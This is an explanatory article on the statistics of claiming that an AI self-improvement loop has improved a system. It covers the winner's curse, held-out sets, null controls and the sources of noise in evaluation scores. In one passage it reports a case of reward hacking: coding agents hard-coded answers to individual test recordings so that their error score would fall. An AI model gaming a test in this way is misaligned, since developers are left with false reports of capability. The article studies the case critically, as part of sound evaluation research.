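# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that an AI system has improved itself

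## What is a self-improvement loop, and what does its score measure?

A self-improvement loop is a process that repeatedly changes some part of an AI system, scores the changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps or discards the change, without a human deciding each step. Most loops today change a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) or the software around it. This software, called a harness or scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model carry out tasks.

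The idea of a program that improves itself predates language models. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only once it had proved that the rewrite would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that such proofs are out of reach for practical systems. Their system, like other current ones, instead runs the rewritten version on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with checkable results, and treats a higher score as evidence of improvement. Testing made self-improvement feasible, but the score is a measurement with some error, so a higher score does not prove that the rewrite helped.

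### One generation, step by step

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a simple loop that tries to improve the written instruction given to a small language model. The instruction starts out one sentence long, and the model uses it to answer questions such as grade-school arithmetic problems.

Each round, or generation, starts from the incumbent, the version of the instruction the loop currently keeps. The proposer, the model that writes the changes, receives the incumbent, a description of the task and four questions the system got wrong. It uses these to write four revised instructions, called candidates. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, the proposer also answers the questions, so the system is rewriting its own instructions.

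The loop then runs every candidate on the selection set, the tasks whose scores decide which version survives. Write $S_{\text{new}}$ for the number of selection tasks that a candidate solves, $S_{\text{old}}$ for the number that the incumbent solves, and $n$ for the size of the set. The candidate's measured gain is then

$$\text{measured gain} = \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{n}.$$

The last step is the acceptance rule. The simplest rule, called "greedy", makes the candidate with the largest measured gain the new incumbent if that gain is above zero. Suppose the incumbent solves 50 tasks out of 100 and the four candidates solve 47, 49, 50 and 53. The last candidate has a measured gain of three points, so it becomes the incumbent. If no candidate had solved more than 50, the old incumbent would have stayed. The next generation starts from the current incumbent and, in Hu and Tang's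 loop as in most others, reuses the same selection tasks.

A greedy acceptance rule accepts any edit that scores higher than the current model, however small the margin. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a loop in which a model writes programs that alter its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Each generation produced eight candidates, and the loop graded each candidate on four answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. In the third generation, the loop accepted the best edit because it beat the current model by 0.10 percentage points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000.

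### What a loop can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts these systems by the part that changes: the model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, or the architecture that connects them. Four examples cover most of this range.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that changes prompts. A language model reads records of the system's attempts and rewrites a prompt, and the loop tests the rewrite on a larger set of tasks only if it did better on a small batch. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source files. Zhang and colleagues found that its success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations. In Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), an agent edits a single-file training script for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps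 the edit if the resulting model predicts a validation text better. Loops that change weights usually rely on self-training, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, the loop keeps those with the correct final answer, and further training on them produces the next model. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes this cycle step by step.

Not all of these systems compare one incumbent with one challenger. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, including agents that score below their parents. Both still select by score at the end. GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on its validation set, and the headline figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine is its best agent's score. A self-training loop, by contrast, filters answers rather than versions of the model. Versions are scored when someone compares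 the new model with the old one, as Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did in *Phantom Gains* after each of three rounds of training on batches of 256 problems.

The "self" in self-improvement can also be loose. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, a report for *Fortune*, notes that the agent in autoresearch tunes a different, much smaller model. This distinction matters a lot for speculation about runaway AI progress but very little for the statistics, which depend on how many versions the loop tries, how noisy their scores are, and how it picks among them.

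### The score as an estimate

A developer who scores a system on a hundred arithmetic problems wants to know how it will do on arithmetic problems in general. The hundred problems are a sample from that population. The system's true performance, $p$, is the probability that it solves a problem drawn at random from the population. The score is an estimate of $p$, and a different hundred problems would have given a somewhat different score. A second run on the same hundred might also give a different score, because a language model often answers the same question differently on another attempt.

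The standard error is the usual measure of how far such an estimate tends to stray. A single task comes out as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent tasks divides the variance by $n$, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a system with a true solve rate of 50%, the standard error on 100 tasks is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, or five percentage points. The system would score between 45% and 55% on roughly seven in ten such sets of tasks, and below 40% or above 60% on about one in thirty. The candidate that replaced the incumbent had 53 correct answers against 50, a difference of less than one standard error, so it may be better than the incumbent, no different, or worse.

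Adding tasks reduces the standard error slowly. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, so at 50% accuracy an error of 2.5 points needs 400 tasks, while the 16 tasks in Hu and Tang's smallest selection sets leave an error of 12.5 points. Tasks that require an agent to repair real software are expensive to run, so developers are tempted to use few of them. In *TDAD* (2026), a project on coding agents, an agent improved a software tool over 15 iterations, scoring each change on between 5 and 25 SWE-bench tasks. The loop accepted four changes, and the share of bugs resolved rose from 12% to 60%. On 25 tasks, that would be a rise from three bugs to fifteen, which is too large to attribute to the luck of one draw. But the standard error of a score near 50% on 25 tasks is ten points, and a single extra bug moves the score by four. Such a log can support the claim that something improved, but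 it is weak evidence of which of the four changes helped, or by how much.

The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws and applies only to a share of tasks solved. It does not cover measures like the one in autoresearch, which is an average prediction error over text. Those scores are also noisy, but estimating their noise requires a different calculation. More importantly, the formula applies to a version chosen before anyone saw its score. A loop picks the version with the highest score after seeing the results, which biases the winner's score upward, an effect known as the winner's curse.

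### Selection set and held-out set

The remedy, in principle, is to score the chosen version again on a held-out set, meaning tasks that had no part in choosing it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts tasks as held-out only if nobody has used them to select changes, checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) or settings. This condition applies to the researchers as well as the loop. If a team runs five variants of its method and publishes the one with the best test score, it has used its test set as a selection set.

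A task set's label doesn't reliably show whether the set was used to pick the winner or to measure the final result. GEPA calls the set that picks the winner a "validation set", and Zhang and Li call it a "gate set". Both papers use a separate test set for the final result. In some other papers, "held-out" means only that the proposer could not read the tasks, even though scores on those tasks decided which versions were kept.

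With two sets there are two differences to keep apart, and Hu and Tang give each a name. Inflation belongs to one version: its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set. Overstatement belongs to a gain: the gain measured on the selection set minus the gain measured on the held-out set. An invented example, in percent of tasks solved:

| | Selection set | Held-out set | Difference |
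|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 52 | 50 | 2 (inflation) |
| Final version | 64 | 55 | 9 (inflation) |
| Gain | 12 | 5 | 7 (overstatement) |

The loop's log would show a gain of 12 points, but the system's real gain is 5, measured on tasks that played no part in the selection. The 7-point difference is the inflation in the final version's score minus the inflation in the starting version's.

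Overstatement and inflation can have opposite signs, as Zhang and Li's results show. Over five generations, the score on their gate set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, a gain of 2.50 points, while the score on their test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 1.45. The overstatement is therefore 1.05 points. The final model's inflation, however, is −1.30, because the gate problems were harder for this model from the beginning, when its inflation was −2.35. Someone who looked only at the final model would see a test score above the gate score and conclude that nothing was inflated. Subtracting the starting model's inflation removes the difference in difficulty. With 500 problems in each set, chance could account for an overstatement of about one point, so this run illustrates the arithmetic but does not prove that selection distorted the result.

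A held-out score is still an estimate. Hu and Tang's held-out sets have 600 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about two points. The held-out set removes the bias from selection, but only more data will reduce the noise.

### Lucky winners and cheating winners

A score can also rise because the system has found a way around the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript, and to keep any change that lowered an error score. Three runs with Anthropic's Claude Code produced general-purpose programs with an average error of 0.078. Three runs with OpenAI's Codex reached 0.007, largely because each program contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers as answers to individual test recordings. In a second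 round, the researchers added a held-out set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coding disappeared, but the researchers made all four changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible.

Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and it differs from statistical error in its cause. The Codex programs scored well because of something anyone can find by reading their code. A lucky candidate has ordinary code or an ordinary prompt, and the grader worked correctly. Its score is too high only because the loop tried several versions and this one happened to draw tasks or answers that suited it. The usual defences against cheating therefore do nothing about luck. *TDAD* ran its tests from a read-only script with a checksum to reveal tampering, and Zhang and Li hid the gate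 problems from the model that wrote the edits. Both precautions are sensible, but a greedy rule will still promote lucky candidates with both in place.

The subject here is honest error, which can produce a log that looks like progress without any misbehaviour by the system or its developers. A greedy loop discards every candidate that scores lower than the incumbent. As long as it reuses the same tasks and the incumbent's recorded score, the best score in the log can only stay flat or rise, whether or not any candidate is truly better. The question is therefore how much of a rise in the score reflects real improvement.

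In one overnight Autoresearch run of 126 experiments, VentureBeat reported, the error measure fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Those figures come from the same measurements used to choose which edits to keep. In a longer run of about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all of them to a larger model, and the time to reach a fixed standard dropped 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Because the agent had tuned the smaller model, the speed-up on the larger one is much better evidence of a real gain than the log is. However, it is evidence only for the 20 changes combined, and several of them could have no effect.

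## How much improvement does a loop report when nothing has improved?

Suppose a system answers 100 true-or-false questions by guessing. Its true accuracy is 50% under any instruction, so rewriting the instruction has no effect on it. A greedy loop tries 99 rewrites, one after another, and keeps each one that beats the best score recorded so far. On average, it will accept about four of them and report a gain of 12.5 points.

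Both figures come from a theorem that Chen and colleagues call the null-loop benchmark. They write each measured score as the version's true performance plus an error. They assume that every proposal's true performance equals that of the starting version, and that the errors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

### Why four changes and 12.5 points

Because true performance is the same for every version, comparing two scores amounts to comparing two errors. At any point in the run, the incumbent is the version with the largest error so far, counting the starting version. Proposal number $i$ replaces it only if its own error is the largest of the $i+1$ errors drawn up to then. Each of those errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is $1/(i+1)$. That is one half for the first proposal, one third for the second, and one in a hundred for the ninety-ninth.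 Adding up the chances for $N$ proposals gives

$$\text{expected accepted changes} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 proposals the sum is 4.2, however noisy the scores are. Better measurement would make each false gain smaller, but the loop would still accept just as many.

The size of the gain does depend on the noise. The final incumbent has the largest of $N+1$ errors, while the starting version's error is zero on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

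$$\text{expected reported gain} = \sigma \, m_{N+1},$$

where $m_{N+1}$ is the expected maximum of $N+1$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is 2.51. With the five-point standard error of a score near 50% on 100 tasks, the gain comes to about 12.5 points. This is the winner's curse in its purest form, since the whole gain is luck. The same two formulas give the following averages for other numbers of useless proposals, again with $\sigma$ at five points:

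| Useless proposals | Accepted changes | Reported gain (points) | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 0 |

A developer could easily mistake such a log for a learning curve. The first ten proposals produce about two of the four accepted changes and more than 60% of the gain. Successes then become rare, as they would if the loop had made the easy improvements first and left the hard ones. So a curve that rises quickly and then flattens is not evidence of real progress.

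The false gain also grows slowly with the number of proposals. Going from 99 proposals to 1,000 adds less than four points. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the false gain.

How the loop groups its proposals makes almost no difference to the false gain. Chen and colleagues note that this gain grows with the number of candidates scored, not with the number of rounds. A loop that tries 100 useless rewrites in 25 generations of four ends with almost the same top score as one that tries them one at a time. The grouped loop accepts slightly fewer changes, about 3.5, because it can accept only one per generation.

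If nothing has improved, the final version's expected gain on held-out tasks is zero, provided that the held-out score isn't biased in favour of whichever version won. A grader that prefers the same style of answer during selection and on the held-out tasks would introduce such a bias. A developer can also measure the false gain with a null control, by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. The gain from this run estimates what selection alone produces.

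### When the versions share their luck

The guessing system was a convenient example because its errors are independent, even though every version answers the same 100 questions. Errors in a real loop are rarely independent, because the candidates are rewrites of one instruction and the same model runs them all on the same tasks. If the task set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared rise doesn't affect which version wins.

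Suppose every version solves 40 of the 100 tasks, no version solves another 40, and each version has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The expected score is still 50%, but only those 20 tasks can produce differences between versions. The standard deviation of the score is therefore $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25} \approx 2.2$ tasks, compared with 5 when all 100 tasks are even chances. After 99 useless proposals, the loop would still report a sizeable gain of about 5.5 points, though this is less than half the 12.5 points it would report with 100 even chances.

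More generally, if the errors of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, the expected false gain under normal errors is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_{N+1}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the false gain falls from 12.5 points to 8.9, and at 0.9 it falls to 4.0. At a correlation of 1, all the scores are equal and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the loop accepts nothing. At any correlation below 1, the expected number of accepted changes stays at 4.2, because a shared error moves all the scores without changing their order. This count is therefore an even worse measure of progress than the reported gain.

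Near-duplicate candidates also reduce the false gain. If 99 proposals contain only nine distinct behaviours, the loop is taking the best of ten draws, counting the incumbent, and the false gain drops to about 7.7 points. This holds only if duplicates get identical scores. If a model's answers vary between attempts, scoring the same prompt twice gives two draws, and the loop can report a gain by resubmitting its incumbent unchanged.

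A greedy rule rejects candidates that tie the current top score, which lowers the guessing system's expected number of accepted changes from 4.2 to about 3.6. The reported gain stays at 12.5 points because accepting a tied candidate would not have raised the top score.

These departures shrink the false gain or leave it unchanged, but another can enlarge it. The theorem assumes that each candidate's luck is a fresh draw. If each rewrite instead keeps the incumbent's answers on 90 questions and guesses again on only ten, the loop can accumulate lucky answers, and its score will climb well past 62.5%. Something like this can happen when the proposer is shown failures from the selection set and writes rules that fit those particular tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore call their benchmark a reference point rather than a bound.

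### When some candidates really are better

Most developers would object that their proposals are not all useless. Let each candidate's true effect, meaning its true performance minus the incumbent's, vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. The loop measures each effect with an independent error of standard deviation $e$. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true effect is

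$$\text{expected true effect} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{measured gain} - \mu).$$

The shrinkage ratio is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and noise has a standard deviation of 4, the ratio is $4/(4+16) = 0.2$. If the average proposal does nothing, the best estimate of the true gain behind a measured gain of 5 points is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ point. If the average proposal lowers the score by 2 points, the estimate is $-2 + 0.2 \times 7 = -0.6$, so a candidate that scored 5 points higher is probably slightly worse. Statisticians call this pull toward the average regression to the mean, and noise alone can cause it, even when the test has no flaws.

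Animal breeders have used the same arithmetic since the 1930s in the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$. Here $S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the herd average, $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, and $h^2$ is the heritable share of the variation. If a fifth of the variation is heritable, a farmer who breeds from cows that give 10 litres more than average should expect their offspring to give 2 litres more than average.

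Hu and Tang adapt this rule to a loop that picks the best of $K$ candidates in a generation. They split the noise into two parts. One part is common to all the candidates, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same tasks. An incumbent that got lucky makes all of them look bad. The other part, with standard deviation $e_\eta$, belongs to each candidate separately, and it is the only part that can affect which of them wins. If the loop draws a fresh set of tasks, the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

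$$\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}\right)\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The square root times $\kappa_K$ is the winner's measured lead over the average of its generation, and the bracket is the share of that lead due to luck.

With $s = 2$ and $e_\eta = 4$ again, the best of four candidates will measure 4.6 points above the average candidate, of which 0.9 is real and 3.7 is luck. With sixteen candidates the lead is 7.9 points, of which 1.6 is real and 6.3 is luck. Trying more candidates does find a better one, but the overstatement grows along with the true gain. If the candidates do not differ at all, $s$ is zero and the entire lead is luck.

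The formula assumes normal distributions, and Hu and Tang checked how much that matters. In special runs, they also scored every candidate on their held-out set so they could compare a winner's measured lead with its real one. Across nine settings, the share of the lead that was real differed from the predicted share by 0.064 on average. Most of this error came from occasional disastrous rewrites, which spread the true effects much more widely than a normal curve allows and make the measured leads look more trustworthy than they are. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. The runs also confirmed that candidates share much of their noise, since only 44% to 60% of the noise variance was specific to individual candidates.

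The optimizer's curse shrinks as the true differences between alternatives grow. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated three alternatives whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, each estimated with a standard error of one. A mistake in the simulation made their published figures too low, and they gave the right ones in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If the three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. If they lie one standard error apart, it is still 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), although the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, it is 0.07. A loop whose candidates differ by less than the noise in their scores is at the high end of that range.

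### How a loop can decline while every accepted change reports a gain

The calculation so far applies to the best-scoring candidate, whether or not it scores higher than the incumbent. Accepting a candidate only if it scores higher adds a further bias, which is worst when the candidates are harmful.

Hu and Tang give a stark example. A single candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by $e$, exactly one standard error of the comparison. It can get through only if its luck exceeds $e$, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is the mean of the part of the normal curve beyond one standard deviation:

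$$e\,\frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,e,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. Subtract the true loss of $e$ and the accepted candidate reports a gain of $0.53\,e$ on average. With a standard error of five points, the log would show an improvement of about 2.6 points for a change that cost 5.

Repeating this step produces a steady decline. Suppose that every proposal makes the system one point worse, that the comparison has a standard error of five points, and that the loop draws fresh tasks each generation. With one proposal per generation, the loop accepts 42% of them. After 20 generations it has accepted about eight changes, with an average reported gain of 3.6 points each, and the system is about eight points worse. More proposals per generation speed up the decline. With four proposals tested independently, the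 loop accepts a harmful change in 89% of generations. Testing each proposal on more tasks slows the decline.

A researcher could detect this decline by plotting the incumbent's score on each fresh set of tasks, because that score has no selection bias and would fall. The reported gains alone would not show it.

On fresh tasks, a greedy loop would accept about half of 99 useless proposals. With reused tasks and recorded scores, it accepts about four, because every later candidate has to beat the lucky score that won the incumbent its place. Luck in earlier rounds therefore gives some protection against later mistakes, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. The same effect may also make the loop reject real improvements that fail to match an inflated score.

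Loops with mostly harmful proposals exist. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they started from. Actual decline has been harder to demonstrate. Three early runs lost accuracy on one task, sorting banking questions by topic. Eight new runs, which Hu and Tang planned in advance to test this, ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, within the margin of error. The drift provably follows from the model, but their experiments don't establish that it happens in real loops. The model also implies that when most proposals are harmful, a loop should accept only those whose measured gain exceeds some threshold above zero.

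### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described how, when oil companies bid on drilling rights of uncertain value, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated the oil. In 1974 K. C. Brown discussed a similar bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and in 1984 the organisation theorists J. Richard Harrison and James March described the "postdecision surprise" that follows when someone picks the option with the best estimate. Even without rival bidders, a person who chooses this way among their own estimates will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

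Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse and proposed a Bayesian remedy, which amounts to shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing them. The name may have mattered as much as the mathematics. In a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls co-writing a paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", that contained much the same analysis and appeared a year after theirs. By his count, it has been cited three times in 20 years.

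A self-improvement loop most closely resembles A/B testing, in which a company shows a new feature to a random share of its users and launches it if the results are good. Lee and Shen (2018) show in *Winner's Curse* that adding up the measured effects of every launched feature gives too high a total, because good luck helped some of them pass. The correction Gelman recommends in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* is again a form of shrinkage. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that shrinkage removes the bias from the total if the company's prior beliefs about its features are correct. Mudd and colleagues (2026) at Meta report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their method leaves less bias than existing methods, even when the assumptions are substantially wrong.

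Getting the prior right is difficult. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested shrinkage with a normal prior on data about American neighbourhoods, ranked by how well children who grow up there do as adults. In simulations covering 50 metropolitan areas, the method's intervals should have contained the truth about 95% of the time, but the actual rate ranged from 1% to just over 80%, depending on the area. It tended to be lower where the normal curve fitted badly. A normal prior may also be a bad fit for Hu and Tang's lopsided rewrites.

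Andrews and colleagues propose corrections that need no prior. One of them, conditional inference, takes the identity of the winner as given and finds the range of true values compatible with its score. If the runner-up is close behind, this interval can be nearly useless, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that it can even be infinitely long. A hybrid method keeps the interval shorter by combining it with a cautious one that holds for all the options at once. For the neighbourhoods, the ordinary estimate of the benefit of moving to a selected area was 12.25 percentile points of adult income, compared with 10.27 for the hybrid method and 8.19 for the conditional one. Correcting for selection also reduced precision. The average interval grew from 1.13 points wide to 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one.

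They use their other example to caution against blaming every disappointment on the curse. JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts in the 1980s, found little effect on earnings at 12 of its 13 sites. At the other, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to reproduce the programme at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same period, a difference smaller than its standard error.

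Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure, and that something about the San Jose programme, perhaps its links with local employers, had not carried over elsewhere. In simulations based on the original trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time. But their corrections barely changed the San Jose estimate, because the measured effect was large compared with its noise. The centre had also done well in a separate trial.

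None of these corrections transfers directly to a self-improvement loop, because they deal with one choice among a fixed set of options. A loop makes dozens of choices in a row, usually on the same tasks, and each choice determines which options come next.

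## How noisy are the scores, and where does the noise come from?

A loop of useless proposals produces a false gain proportional to $\sigma$, the noise in a single score. For a system that solves half of 30 tasks, the standard-error formula gives a $\sigma$ of 9.1 points. This noise comes from random variation in both the choice of tasks and the system's attempts at them, and repeating the test reduces only the variation from the attempts.

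### Splitting the variance

Let $x$ be the probability that the system solves a given task. A developer draws $n$ tasks, runs each one $K$ times and averages the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of such a score into two terms. For tasks with right-or-wrong answers they are

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{nK}.$$

The left-hand term comes from the choice of tasks, and it is large when some tasks are much easier for the system than others. The right-hand term comes from run-to-run variation on fixed tasks, and it is the only one that contains $K$.

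Suppose there are 30 questions, of which the system always solves 10, never solves 10, and solves the other 10 half the time. Only the results on the last 10 can change between passes, so the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.25} \approx 1.6$ across passes, or 5.3 percentage points. Averaging ten passes reduces this to 1.7 points.

Now suppose the 30 questions came from a large pool with the same mix. The solve probabilities 1, 0 and 0.5 have a variance of 1/6, so the choice of questions contributes $\sqrt{(1/6)/30}$, or 7.5 points, however many passes the developer runs. Spending the same money on new questions works much better:

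| Design | Model calls | Run-to-run (points) | Choice of questions (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one pass | 30 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 30 questions, ten passes | 300 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 300 questions, one pass | 300 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The relevant measure of noise depends on the claim. For a claim that a system does well on these 30 questions, the run-to-run noise is enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. For a claim that the system is good at arithmetic, the total noise applies. A claim that a method of self-improvement works must also account for variation between reruns of the whole loop, which could produce different final systems from the same start.

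In a self-improvement loop, scoring each candidate over repeated passes makes it less likely that one wins through lucky answers. It doesn't help detect a candidate that suits only these 30 questions, because that candidate's score would stay high in every pass.

Published error bars sometimes cover only the noise between runs, not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, for this. Training curves have the same weakness because every point comes from the same questions.

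Xu and colleagues met a similar problem when they tested whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points. They then used 50 prompts, with four answers to each, and ran the test three times on the same stored models. For one training method, the measured changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The middle result was statistically significant, so someone who had run only that test could have reported it as a real change. Answers to the same prompt are not independent observations, so a better test would need more prompts.

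When a developer compares two versions on the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, because both versions face the same hard ones. Wang found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise in such comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the run-to-run noise, and about a sixth of it for two training runs that started from the same model. A candidate and its incumbent are also closely related, so repeated passes through the questions may help a self-improvement loop more than the 30-question example suggests.

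The variation between runs on each question gives a far more precise estimate of run-to-run noise than the usual method, which is to run the benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the totals. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual questions.

### Why the same system gets different scores

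The most familiar source of run-to-run variation is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, reports running every benchmark three times and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a benchmark with 100 questions.

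Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most likely token (greedy decoding), which removes run-to-run variation. Miller advises against it unless the developer wants to study the model at that temperature, because it can increase the variance from the choice of questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The variance from the choice of questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single pass stays at 1/4, but repeating the same questions can no longer reduce it.

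Greedy decoding (temperature zero) does not remove all run-to-run variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces much of what remains to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which varies in size with how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects rounding. For example, on a computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Thinking Machines sent one large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

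Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, the same 200 mathematics problems twice with greedy decoding. The verdict changed between right and wrong on 16 problems (8%) with 64 requests in progress at once, and on four (2%) with one request at a time. Batching was therefore the main cause, though the researchers could not control what else the hosted service was processing.

Graders can vary too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning methods are across runs, found that replacing the usual evaluation function with a perfect grader improved average quality and reduced the variance. Errors in the usual grader had affected the search for an answer as well as the final score.

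Loops that change a model's weights add randomness from training. The random seed determines the starting values of the new weights and the order of the training data, among other things. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one form of self-training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on the same 175 problems with three different seeds. Had they used only the first seed, they would have reported an improvement. Another method, based on reinforcement learning, collapsed into endless repetition with every seed, but this took one, two or three rounds of training depending on the seed.

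Measuring directly how much scores vary with starting weights and data order requires training the model several times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models, varying both, and found that the noise from both sources correlated strongly, across benchmarks, with the fluctuation among the last few checkpoints of a single training run. That fluctuation can therefore serve as a guide that needs less compute.

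### Errors that repetition leaves in place

A limit on answer length can make a change of style look like a loss of ability. Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens and mark an unfinished answer wrong. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solutions written by a larger model, and it picked up the larger model's long-winded style. After one round, the share of answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Judged by the number of problems lost, this looked like the most destructive of their methods, but accuracy among finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That increase probably overstates the improvement, because models tend to finish easy problems more often than hard ones. More passes under the same limit would have given the same misleading result.

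Faulty tasks are another source of fixed error. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some had the wrong time or memory budgets, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. A task that no version can pass lowers every score equally and does little harm to a comparison. A task that breaks when an outside package changes does more harm, because the incumbent may have passed it before the change and the candidate may fail it afterwards. A loop could also raise its score by adapting to the fault, without improving the system.

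### A model that never trained

All these sources can act at once, and their combined effect is hard to work out from theory. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues measured it with a null control, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B that went through the same evaluation as the trained copies.

STaR, one of the training methods, trains a model on its own solutions that reach the known answers. Majority-vote training needs no answer key and keeps the solutions that agree with the model's most common answer in eight attempts. A reinforcement-learning version used the same vote as its reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies on correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. This is distillation, not self-improvement, but it tested whether the audit could detect a real gain.

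Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems, so the researchers also looked at individual problems. With one greedy answer per problem, the frozen model appeared to lose nine of 200 problems and gain six between two evaluations, so 7.5% of its verdicts flipped. Yet it solved one of the "lost" problems about 90% of the time in both evaluations. When the researchers sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a change only if the solve rate clearly crossed 50%, the frozen model lost one problem and gained none.

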